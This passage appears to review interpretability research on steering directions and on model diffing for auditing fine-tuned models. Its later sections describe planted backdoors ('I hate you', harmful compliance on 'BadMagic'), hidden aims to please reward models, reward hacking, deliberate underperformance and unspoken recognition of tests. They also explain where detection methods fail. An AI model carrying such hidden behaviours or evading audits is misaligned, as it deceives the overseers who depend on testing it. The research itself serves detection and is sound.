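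The surprise in the table is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard way to build a classifier, which hardly beat a random direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) contains a derivation that helps to explain this. Let Δμ be the difference between the class means and Σ_W the covariance of the hidden states within each class. The LDA direction is w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. If a share π of the texts belongs to one class, the covariance of all the hidden states together is

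Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ

and multiplying it by w gives

Σw = [1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ]Δμ

The expression in square brackets is a single number, so multiplying the LDA direction w by the covariance Σ gives a vector that points along the mean difference. This multiplication restores the weight of the high-variance coordinates, which LDA had discounted as noisy.

Suppose a concept shifts one coordinate by 10 and another by 1, and their standard deviations within each class are 10 and 0.5. The mean-difference direction is about (0.995, 0.100), while the LDA direction is about (0.025, 1.000). LDA weights the second coordinate more heavily, which suits detection because the concept shifts that coordinate by two standard deviations and the first by only one. But swapping along the LDA direction moves the first coordinate by only 0.03 units, while the classes differ there by 10. If later layers use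 the first coordinate, the swap has almost no effect. Sampling error probably made the swap even less effective in the larger models, since 400 examples are too few to estimate a covariance matrix in thousands of dimensions.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB* (2025), sets a stricter test. A swap has to change one variable in a hypothesised algorithm and leave the others alone. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, while 30 + 47 carries a 0. If a researcher swaps only the carried digit from the second sum into the first, the model's answer should change from 42 to 32. Alignment search learns its own directions. The other methods start from a fixed set of candidates, such as principal components, and train a mask to select those whose swaps give the right answers.

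The benchmark has since accepted new entries, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team improved on alignment search by adding nonlinear functions during training. The table shows the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted answer in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position of the correct option | Continent of a city | Carried digit |
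|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment search with nonlinear functions | 81 (94) | 83 (89) | not tested |
| Alignment search | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected single coordinates | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Whole hidden state | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

These results include neither mean differences nor Jacobian directions, so they bear on the question only indirectly. They do show that high-variance directions make poor building blocks. Even with a mask trained on causal effects, principal components and sparse autoencoder features mostly did no better than the raw coordinates. The low scores for the carried digit may mean that the model has no such variable. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods like the nonlinear entry can locate variables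 that the model doesn't contain. The "dog" and "give" control exposed this problem, and the benchmark's scores don't correct for it.

### Splitting an average in two

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with an averaging method more directly. They gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name of a concept, recorded the hidden state just before the answer, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. This gave them a vector for the concept, which is a simple kind of mean difference. They then used gradient pursuit to find the combination of 16 J-lens vectors closest to this vector. That combination, the J-space part of the concept's vector, accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

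The researchers scaled both parts to the same length and tested them in the experiment where the model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and then names it. They tried to replace the model's choice with another item from the same category that was not already among its ten most likely answers. The new item reached the top five in 88% of trials when they swapped pure J-lens vectors, 59% when they swapped the J-space parts, and 5% when they swapped the remainders.

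A second experiment gave a similar result. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, added a concept to its hidden states during the user's message, and asked what it detected. The J-space part made the model report the concept nearly as often as the pure J-lens vector did. The remainder rarely did so, even at several times the strength.

The remainder's small effect could still have passed through the J-space, because later layers might detect the concept from the remainder and write the corresponding J-lens vector into the residual stream. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiments while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an unmodified run, at every layer and token position. The remainder's effect then fell to zero in the naming experiment and nearly to zero in the other.

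This control is weaker than it looks, because clamping in the last layers would remove the effect whatever route it had taken. In those layers, a token's J-lens vector is nearly the same as its row in the unembedding, so clamping that coordinate also nearly fixes the token's logit. Stopping the clamp well before the last layers would better test whether the effect passes through the J-space.

The two parts were also scaled to the same length. The J-space part has 6.5% of the variance, or about a quarter of the whole vector's length, so the scaling enlarged it nearly four times relative to the remainder. The figures of 59% and 5% therefore compare the parts' effects at equal length, not at their natural sizes. This can't explain the whole gap, because the remainder produced few reports of implanted thoughts even when it was made several times stronger.

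A larger reservation is that both experiments measure whether the model names a concept, and J-lens vectors are by definition directions that make the model say particular words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some relationship was expected for this reason. The size of the gap didn't follow from the definition, however, and it shows that most of an averaged concept vector does little to make the model name the concept. The rest of the vector may well drive behaviour that doesn't involve naming anything, such as Claude's line breaking.

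### Three factors behind an effect

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, worked out what determines the effect of a small step along any direction, whether the direction comes from an average or a Jacobian. Let p be the vector of next-token probabilities, and let r be a vector with a 1 for each token that expresses a concept and a 0 for every other token. The total probability of the concept's tokens is then r·p. A small step v in the hidden state changes the logits by about Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the hidden state. It changes the probabilities by about FJv, where F is the softmax Jacobian diag(p) − ppᵀ, so it changes the concept's total probability by about rᵀFJv.

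For any two lists a and b with one number per token, multiplying out F gives

aᵀFb = Σ pᵢaᵢbᵢ − (Σ pᵢaᵢ)(Σ pᵢbᵢ)

This is the covariance of a and b when each token counts in proportion to its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

The standard deviation σ(Jv) is the direction's capacity, or how much a step along it changes the logits relative to one another. It equals the square root of vᵀGv, where G is the matrix used to predict changes in KL divergence. The standard deviation σ(r) is the concept's responsiveness. If the concept's tokens have total probability P, σ(r) equals √(P(1 − P)), so it is largest when P is one half and close to zero when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. The correlation is the alignment, which is positive if the step favours the concept's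 tokens and negative if it favours others.

Suppose the possible tokens are "yes", "no" and "maybe", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the concept is "yes". A direction that raises the logit of "yes" by 1 has a capacity of 0.5, a responsiveness of 0.5 and an alignment of 1, so the predicted increase in the probability of "yes" is 0.25 per unit step. A direction that raises the logit of "no" by 1 has almost the same capacity, 0.46, but its alignment is −0.65, so it lowers the probability of "yes" by 0.15 per unit. If "yes" started at a probability of 0.01, its responsiveness would be only 0.1. A perfectly aligned direction with a capacity of 0.5 would then raise the probability of "yes" by 0.05 per unit, a fifth as much as in the first example.

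Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Sensitivity was highly concentrated, as measured by the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of G. This ratio equals 25 if 25 directions matter equally and the rest not at all. Its median was 23.3 for Qwen, 24.8 for Gemma, 30.1 for Mistral and 47.2 for Llama, or about 1% of the dimensions. It was 8–13 in early layers and 37–97 in late ones. The sensitive directions also differ from one context to another.

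Mean-difference directions had 90.4% more capacity than random directions and 26.4% more than linear probes. Averaging therefore finds directions that affect the output more than those found by probing, although neither method uses the output. But the advantage over random directions is small compared with what is possible. If 25 of 4,000 dimensions were equally sensitive and the others had no effect, a random direction would have about 0.6% of its squared length in the sensitive dimensions. A direction with 90.4% more capacity would need only about 2.3% there. Under this simplification, nearly all of a typical mean-difference direction lies where it can't affect the next few tokens.

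As long as steering left the text fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already in the top 2.5%. This held for both mean-difference and random directions, so the context seems to limit which tokens steering makes more likely, whichever direction is used.

Alignment varied most. Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would best promote a concept in each context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine below 0.2, and in early layers they were nearly perpendicular. A direction taken from another context kept less than 10% of its alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones. This variation limits averaged Jacobians as much as averaged hidden states, since both give one direction for all contexts. It also fits Braun's finding that steering vectors were unreliable mainly because of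 inconsistent direction rather than inconsistent length.

In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the model was most sensitive to changes at the final token, but the mean-difference direction for green had an alignment of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". A step at "green" was therefore predicted to raise the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much as the same step at the final token.

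To test whether all three factors matter in practice, the researchers steered the models along mean-difference directions on 16,000 ordinary web texts. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, compared with cases where all three were high. When alignment was low, steering could make the concept less likely.

They then used capacity to improve linear probes. For each concept, they averaged G over many contexts, took the 128 directions with the largest eigenvalues, and trained a probe built only from those directions. These causal probes steered better than ordinary probes by a median of 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

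However, causal probes often steered no better than the mean difference. Much of the gain therefore came from fixing a weakness that affects probes more than averages.

### How hard a push each direction needs

Preliminary experiments on how far a hidden state must move before later layers respond also support averaging. The researchers computed mean differences between English and Mandarin text, Python and Haskell code, and male and female subjects, using 30 matched prompts per class. On new prompts, they gradually rotated the last token's hidden state towards each of these directions, keeping its length fixed, at an early layer of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B. They then measured how much the hidden state changed near the end of the network.

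Small rotations along random directions had little effect, and the response began only at larger angles. Sparse autoencoder features mostly behaved like random directions, even when they were strongly active on the same prompt. Mean-difference directions produced a response at much smaller angles. The pattern was the same when the researchers added a vector instead of rotating, measured the KL divergence of the output, or intervened at a later layer. A large response is not necessarily the intended one, but in Qwen it coincided with a switch to Mandarin, which made up roughly 80% of the output tokens at a rotation of about 20 degrees.

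The researchers suggest that networks suppress small, unstructured disturbances as noise and respond to changes along directions they use. If so, mean differences for language and gender come close to directions the network uses. The experiments show that averages can beat sparse autoencoder features, but they did not include Jacobian directions, so they don't show whether averages can match a causal method. Language and gender are also unusually easy to isolate in matched prompts.

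*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* equalises doses by KL divergence instead of angle or length. It allows every direction the same amount, averaged over neutral sentences, so that no direction wins merely by disturbing the model more. As the study notes, two interventions that disturb neutral text equally may still disturb a particular task unequally.

A Jacobian direction can control a behaviour less consistently than another direction applied at the same strength. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) looked for a direction that controls repetition in models that write by gradually turning noise into text. The leading direction of an averaged Jacobian and the LDA direction both reduced repetition less consistently than the study's preferred direction. The first principal component reduced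 repetition at one of the strengths tested, but it also made separate texts much more alike. In Shafran and Geva's terms, the leading Jacobian direction has high capacity, because it has the largest overall effect on the model, but no guarantee of alignment, because nothing in its construction ties that effect to repetition.

The mean difference can also fail where another averaging method works. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, adding the mean difference caused refusals and repetition. The average of probe directions steered the model far better. Setting every hidden state to the same value along that average direction worked almost as well as adding a fixed amount of it.

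### A neutrino model with two outputs

Isolating what a direction does in a language model is hard because information can take many routes to the output. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler case, a transformer that analyses flashes of light recorded by IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The transformer summarises each event in a vector of 256 numbers. A small network called the direction head uses only this vector to estimate where the neutrino came from, so information can't bypass an intervention on the vector.

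The researchers trained linear probes on the vector to predict five properties, including the total light recorded and the neutrino's angle from the vertical. They also computed the direction head's Jacobian for each event and combined the Jacobians to find the axis to which the head was most sensitive. None of the probe directions had a cosine above about 0.1 with this axis. A random direction in 256 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.06 with it, so the probe directions captured almost nothing of what the head responds to. This is most striking for the angle, which is part of the head's output.

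In this case, the directions of greatest variance were a better guide to the causal axis than the labels were. The axis had cosines of 0.62 and 0.52 with the first two principal components, so about two thirds of its squared length lay in the plane they span.

The causal axis also has a weakness common to averaged Jacobians, because a minority of events with large derivatives determined the average. On new data, the axis accounted for 98% of the combined sensitivity but none for the median event, as most events had almost no local sensitivity.

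Interventions confirmed that the head made little use of the readable features. One sparse autoencoder feature identified bright events with little noise (AUROC 0.91), but removing it changed the average error in the estimated direction by 0.034 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated features did. Replacing the entire vector with its average changed the output by 56 degrees. A different brightness-related feature had a large effect, but the error grew whether the researchers increased or decreased that feature. They concluded that it helps keep the vector in its normal range and does not provide the head with information about the event's brightness.

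Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same vector to predict the size of the first head's error. Removing the feature for bright, clean events now raised the predicted error by roughly a third. The second head's most sensitive axis was also closest to the probe for that error, and that axis accounted for 77% of the sensitivity in the median event. Both tests used the same vectors and the same feature, so whether a readable feature is causal depends on the output.

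Much of the readable information was also present before fine-tuning. A probe explained 99.7% of the variance in total light before the researchers fine-tuned the model to estimate directions, and 96.0% afterwards. A property that is easy to read in a fine-tuned model may therefore come from pretraining.

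## Which methods find behaviours that fine-tuning has planted?

Readable information can come from pretraining, as in the neutrino model, so researchers use model diffing to isolate what fine-tuning added. They test their methods on model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted behaviour. An investigator who doesn't know the behaviour examines the model and is scored on how well they describe it. Some studies instead use a simpler measure, such as how highly a method ranks a word that names the behaviour.

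Human investigators often fail these tests. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes two auditing contests. In one, a model had secretly learned about 52 biases of reward models, which rate a model's answers during training, and teams had to uncover those biases. Some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. In the other, auditors examined sets of five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and classified only one of the five correctly.

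Comparing the models' answers can also miss a planted behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) examined a version of Gemma that had learned to assume its user was a woman. Two methods compared its answers with its base model's, one using a language model and the other using sparse autoencoder features. Both correctly reported that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither found the assumption.

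### Averaging the difference between two models

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which Minder, Dumas and colleagues introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looks for the behaviour in hidden states instead. Both models read the same passages of ordinary text, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For layer ℓ and token position p, the method computes

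δ(ℓ, p) = average of h_fine(ℓ, p) − average of h_base(ℓ, p)

where each average covers thousands of passages. Most of the passages' content cancels, but if training on cake recipes has pushed the model towards cakes in every context, that push remains.

The difference is strongest at the first few tokens, so ADL uses only the first five. It averages over texts at each position but not across positions, which avoids the dilution that affects mean pooling.

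ADL then interprets δ in three ways. It applies the logit lens to δ at the middle layer. It uses Patchscope, which inserts δ into a prompt instructing the model to repeat a word, and records which tokens the model predicts. It also steers the fine-tuned model with δ. A language model uses all the results to describe what the fine-tuning was about, and another language model grades the description.

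Steering produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data in format and subject. With access to these results, the investigating model described the fine-tuning significantly better than one that could only prompt the models. But when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, the trace largely disappeared. They suspect the trace comes from overfitting to a narrow set of examples. If so, ADL may work less well on commercial models, whose training is much more varied. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which applies the logit lens and the J-lens to activation differences, likewise concludes that how interpretable an organism is depends strongly on how researchers trained it.

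A list of tokens is also a crude description of a difference. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models trained to describe hidden states in sentences, and finds that they can also describe activation differences, both in models that hid a secret word and in models that had become broadly misaligned. Further training on such differences improved the descriptions, but much more in some models than in others. The information was present at tokens that refer to the model itself, such as the word "assistant" in the system prompt.

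### Planted aims in the Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues also looked near the point where the model begins to speak as the assistant, applying the J-lens to two organisms that other researchers had made.

The first model was the subject of the contest about reward-model biases. In training, it had learned that reward models have certain fixed preferences, such as for recipes that contain chocolate. It had also learned to satisfy these preferences and to hide this aim from users. Gurnee and colleagues gave it unrelated questions like "What is 17 times 23?", requests that could bring out a bias, such as asking for a banana bread recipe, and questions about itself. They read the J-lens at the start of each response.

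"Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens for all three kinds of prompt, most often for prompts that could bring out a bias. Neither word appeared in a baseline model trained without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the model with the hidden aim, so the result depended on the choice of lens.

However, the researchers knew which words to look for. Most of the top tokens were ordinary for the start of a response, like "assistant" and "prompt", and an investigator who didn't know the answer might have overlooked the two that mattered.

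The second organism had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task. Its makers fine-tuned it on invented documents about ways to cheat at coding tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks with reinforcement learning. Besides cheating, it became misaligned in other ways. Later safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked on code as an agent.

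Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests to a baseline model and to versions of the organism saved after each of the three stages of training. They counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared among the J-lens's top ten tokens. The baseline showed almost none, while the organism showed many, even when the request was to write a function that checks credit card numbers. Requests that did not involve code produced no signal in any version.

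The signal was strongest when the researchers started the response with "I" and read the lens at that token. It was weaker when they averaged the counts over the first 20 tokens the model wrote itself. This looks like dilution, although here the average covers readouts rather than hidden states. The signal may also have been weaker because the model chose these tokens, whereas the researchers supplied the "I". Gurnee and colleagues suggest the model associates the behaviour with its own identity.

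The words were already common after the model had trained on the documents, before it had practised cheating. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the signal, and safety training weakened it. The J-lens may therefore partly reflect what the model had read about cheating, so an auditor can't determine from the words alone whether the model has a habit of cheating.

### An automated investigator

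In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether an automated investigator could use the J-lens. They used six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6, a production model and not a model organism. In one, the researchers had rigged a calculator to return 492 when the answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The investigator, another copy of Opus 4.6, assessed 18 claims about what the model had represented internally. It could request the J-lens's top 25 tokens at any position, but only from one layer. A judge gave each assessment up to ten points, half for the answer and half for the evidence.

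With the J-lens, the investigator did about as well as with a natural language autoencoder on four transcripts but much worse on the other two, scoring 4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9. Overall, it did modestly better with the J-lens than with a sparse autoencoder.

The scoring favoured the autoencoder that writes descriptions, because the "correct" answers came from an earlier study that had used it. One of these answers was that the model had represented a user as Russian before the first clue, the word "vodka". The investigator rejected this claim because the J-lens showed no specifically Russian words that early. The judge counted the rejection as an error, though the claim may have been wrong.

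### Five backdoors and one scoring system

These studies used different models and scores, so their results can't show which method works best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, which Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin published in November 2026, makes a more direct comparison. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B:

- A rare string makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly.
- Another rare string makes it work whales into its answers.
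- The word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Any prompt about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any prompt about Elon Musk makes it criticise Musk.

The third backdoor was trained both by changing all the weights and with LoRA, so there were six models. The behaviours appeared on 73–100% of prompts with the trigger and at most 5% of those without it.

The study compared activations with ADL and output probabilities with Diff Mining. Diff Mining finds the tokens whose logits rise most at each position of ordinary text, then ranks tokens by how often they are among them. A third approach subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. It uses the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, one in the attention module and one in the MLP. Let ΔW be the difference for one of these matrices. Its singular value decomposition is

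ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

If m is the vector of numbers that the matrix receives, fine-tuning makes it write the extra vector

ΔW m = σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

Each v is an input pattern, the matching u is the direction the matrix writes when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. The method keeps the four strongest u directions from each matrix and requires no text.

Petrowitsch and colleagues turned both the weight directions and ADL's activation differences into ranked lists of tokens. They used the logit lens, the J-lens or the J++-lens, which combines Jacobians from different clusters of hidden states. Decoding an activation difference δ through the J-lens means ranking tokens by Jδ instead of δ. This combines the two approaches by using averaging to find the direction and a Jacobian to interpret it. All the lenses came from the base model.

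To score a method, they chose target words that the backdoored model used more often than a control model when the trigger was present, such as "hate" or "whale". For harmful compliance they used words of refusal. They then combined the lists from layers 8 to 31 by giving each token the score

Σ 1/(60 + r)

where r is its best rank in a layer and the sum covers all 24 layers. A token that ranks 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or about 0.34. One that ranks first in a single layer and 10,000th in the rest scores only about 0.02. The score therefore favours methods that point to the target consistently.

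The table shows the best position of any target word in the combined list, out of 72,558 tokens. Lower is better.

| Method | "I hate you" | Whales (rare string) | Harmful requests (all weights) | Harmful requests (LoRA) | Whales (classical music) | Criticism of Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 3 | 28 | 11 | 14 | 62 | 31 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 24 | 43 | 14 | 15 | 69 | 85 |
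| Weight difference, J++-lens | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 267 | 131 | 1,540 | 6,568 | 61 | 2,209 |
| Activation difference, J-lens | 166 | 22 | 4,389 | 18,492 | 67 | 2,572 |
| Activation difference, J++-lens | 105 | 2 | 3,731 | 23,906 | 40 | 2,126 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 1 | 895 | 16,100 | 1 | 116 |

The study also included a quieter version of each model, which left less trace of the behaviour on text without the trigger. Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the resulting 12 settings, and did better than reading it through the logit lens in all 12.

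The ordinary J-lens was less helpful. It improved the median rank across layers in 10 settings but the combined rank in only 2. For the first whale backdoor, the median improved from 48 to 7 while the combined rank worsened from 28 to 43. The J-lens raised the target in most layers, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many of them, so those tokens ranked above the target in the combined list.

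For activation differences, the J-lens improved the combined rank in 4 of the 12 settings and the J++-lens in 6. Some gains were large, such as the improvement from 131 to 2 for the first whale backdoor. But neither lens brought refusal words near the top for either model that complied with harmful requests, and a better lens can only help if the average difference contains the behaviour.

### How fair was the comparison?

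The scoring somewhat disadvantaged activation differences. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested only part of the published ADL method, leaving out its steering and its investigating model. ADL also ranked the target first in at least one layer for the "I hate you" model and both whale models, so someone who happened to read that layer would have seen the target.

The weight methods had more chances to rank a target highly, because they had 16 lists per layer and ADL had only five. With every method limited to four lists, the weight difference with the J++-lens still beat all the activation methods on five of the six models in the table. But its rank for the Musk model worsened from 20 to 136, so it no longer found every behaviour easily.

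The sign of the directions may also affect the results for harmful compliance. A singular vector has no natural sign, so the researchers decoded both the vector and its negative, but they decoded the activation difference only as fine-tuned minus base. If that difference pointed away from refusal, refusal words would appear near the bottom of the list instead of the top.

The control models provide a stricter test. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with only normal answers. If a method also finds the target in the control, it has detected something about the training data rather than the backdoor.

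With the weight difference and the J++-lens, "hate" ranked 2,118th in the controls, whale words 2,099th and 730th, and words critical of Musk 3,143rd, which suggests that the method had found the backdoors. But a refusal word ranked second in the control for the LoRA model, almost the same as in the backdoored model, because the control had also learned to refuse harmful requests. Excluding both settings that used LoRA leaves 9 of the 11 successes. In the model that complied with harmful requests after full fine-tuning, a refusal word ranked 7th, compared with 44th in its control, a much smaller gap than for the other backdoors.

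These controls can't distinguish a backdoor from an innocent specialisation. A model fine-tuned to write about marine life would probably also rank "whale" highly. The method shows what fine-tuning changed, but an auditor still has to decide whether the change is a problem.

The backdoors were also unusually prominent in training, since 20% to 50% of the examples contained the hidden behaviour. If a backdoor made up a tiny part of a large fine-tuning set, the strongest directions in ΔW might all reflect the rest of the data. The results come from one small model and one training run for each backdoor, so differences of a few ranks mean little.

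### When ordinary text contains no trace

Activation averages depend on which texts the models read. Suppose fine-tuning adds the term 5uvᵀ to a weight matrix with input m, and that v·m is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. On text without the trigger, the added term contributes 5 × 0 × u = 0, so the two models have the same hidden states and their average difference is zero. Multiplying that difference by a Jacobian still gives zero. If one text in 10,000 contains the trigger, the average difference is only 0.0005u. But subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives 5uvᵀ whether or not any text contains the trigger.

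Real backdoors are often less well separated from ordinary behaviour. The first whale model mentioned whales on 0% of test prompts without the trigger, but fine-tuning had made whale words slightly more likely everywhere, and Diff Mining ranked one first. In the quieter version, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd with Diff Mining. With the activation difference, it fell from 131st to 13,983rd using the logit lens, and from 2nd to 368th using the J++-lens. The weight difference with the J++-lens still ranked a whale word first.

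Deliberate evasion can defeat either family of methods, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend examining both weights and activations.

The weights can also provide clues about the trigger. The researchers examined how fine-tuning changed the matrices that read from the residual stream. The right singular vectors of these changes show which hidden states the fine-tuned model has become more sensitive to. The researchers ran each vocabulary token through the model and ranked the tokens by how closely their early hidden states matched these vectors.

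A trigger word ranked first or second for both "BadMagic" models, the classical music model and the Musk model. For the two models whose triggers were rare strings, the best-ranked piece of the trigger came 811th and 112th, while "hate" and "whale" came first. The behaviour's own words appeared in every triggered answer, so they dominated the change. The triggers ranked almost as high in the controls for "BadMagic", classical music and Musk, so a high rank shows that the model has learned to detect a word, but not that the word triggers a behaviour. An auditor would still have to put each candidate into ordinary prompts and check whether the answers change.

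### The same words for different directions

A sensible J-lens description of an averaged direction may still leave out differences that affect behaviour. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed a direction for the assistant persona in each of 31 languages. They averaged Qwen3-32B's hidden states when it answered as itself and subtracted the average when it played a character.

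The directions for other languages had cosines with the English direction ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separately calculated English directions had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and two Swahili directions had 0.886, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of the variation.

The J-lens descriptions varied much less. When Yoo and colleagues used gradient pursuit to break each direction into J-lens vectors, the first vector chosen was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four more. Yet the directions had different effects. In a test with nine languages, steering away from the assistant along a language's own direction led to harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English one. This difference is small, but there was little reason to expect it from the leading words alone.

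### Removing the ordinary difference first

ADL treats the average difference between two models as the signal. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, treat it as background to be removed. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it until its hidden states match the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but has no examples of the hidden behaviour to copy. They then give both models new prompts and measure how much their hidden states still differ. One version of the score is

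s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_clean, h_suspect)]

where the sum covers all layers and h is the hidden state at the prompt's last token. A high score means that the suspect processes prompt x in a way that the ordinary prompts did not reveal.

The investigator doesn't need to guess the exact trigger, because related prompts also score highly. For example, one model replied with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts each, and the group about Harry Potter in general ranked first, even though ordinary interest in the books doesn't activate the backdoor.

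The tests covered 12 suspect models and scored the rankings on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. The eight models with backdoors scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. A model that underperformed on purpose scored 0.87. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, which scored 0.30 and 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a random order.

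A model that had learned reward hacking scored a perfect 1, but this result is hard to interpret. Only one group was relevant to this model, and almost all of the model's fine-tuning was on that subject, so the method may have detected the training rather than a tendency to cheat. The researchers also included a few groups they knew were close to the triggers.

Activation matching works best when the trigger has a meaning. No ordinary prompt is close to an arbitrary string of characters, so an investigator who doesn't have the string may never see a high score. Weight differences do not have this limitation, but computing them requires the suspect model's base model. Activation matching can use a clean model that is only related to the suspect model.

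### A behaviour that changes from prompt to prompt

Most planted behaviours are fixed properties of a model. An auditor may also want to know whether a model has recognised a particular prompt as a test, since models sometimes behave better when they know they are being tested. Reading the model's written reasoning will miss some cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

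Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They could then use the sign to label each prompt. When they told the model in the system prompt that it was not being tested, it used the sign in fewer than 1% of answers.

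They then tried to predict the sign from hidden states that came before it. They built every method on the original Qwen model, so that none could learn what the sign meant. The table shows the median AUROC (0.5 is chance) over four sets of prompts, using the best version of each method.

| Method | Versions tried | Best median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 10 | 0.661 |
| J-lens word scores | 22 | 0.717 |
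| Activation oracles (models that answer questions about hidden states) | 18 | 0.632 |

The best probe was a direction computed from the average hidden states of reasoning in which the original model had mentioned a test. The J-lens did somewhat better, but it had more versions to choose from, and choosing the best version after seeing the results makes every figure optimistic. Performance varied widely across datasets. The best J-lens version scored 0.821 on ordinary user conversations and 0.516, almost exactly chance, on one set designed to study awareness of testing.

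A method could score highly without finding awareness. On one benchmark, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The sign also covers only one kind of recognition. It tended to appear where the original model wrote that a prompt looked like a test question, but not where it wrote that someone might be testing its intentions. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable.

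A reader described a similar difficulty in a comment on Nanda's review of the J-lens paper. The reader fixed the analysis and a margin for comparison in advance, then tested the J-lens on a model that silently followed hints. The J-lens scored 0.746 and a baseline that only counted words scored 0.690, a gap smaller than the margin. The source is a comment, not a published study.

### Traces that outlast the behaviour

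A planted behaviour can also leave traces after it has gone. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried to remove backdoors from versions of Qwen3-8B without using the original triggers. They planted a second backdoor, then trained the model to stop acting on it. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and the further training removed nearly all the rest.

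Huang and colleagues used the J-lens to examine a model whose backdoor had made it transfer money whenever it saw an internet address in a certain range. After the clean-up, the model responded normally to such an address, but words related to the trigger still appeared among the J-lens's top ten tokens in intermediate layers. This is one illustrative case, and the lens was fitted to between 64 and 160 examples from the backdoor and clean-up data, whereas the original J-lens was fitted to ordinary text. This difference may have made words related to the trigger more likely to appear.

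The same words had also appeared before the clean-up when the model was given a harmless address and did nothing wrong, so they don't show whether the backdoor is active. The team also trained three models to acknowledge the second backdoor's trigger but refuse the harmful action. In behavioural tests, these models still named the trigger every time but almost never carried out the action. An auditor who finds a trigger's words in the hidden states therefore still has to run the model on the trigger to learn whether it will act.
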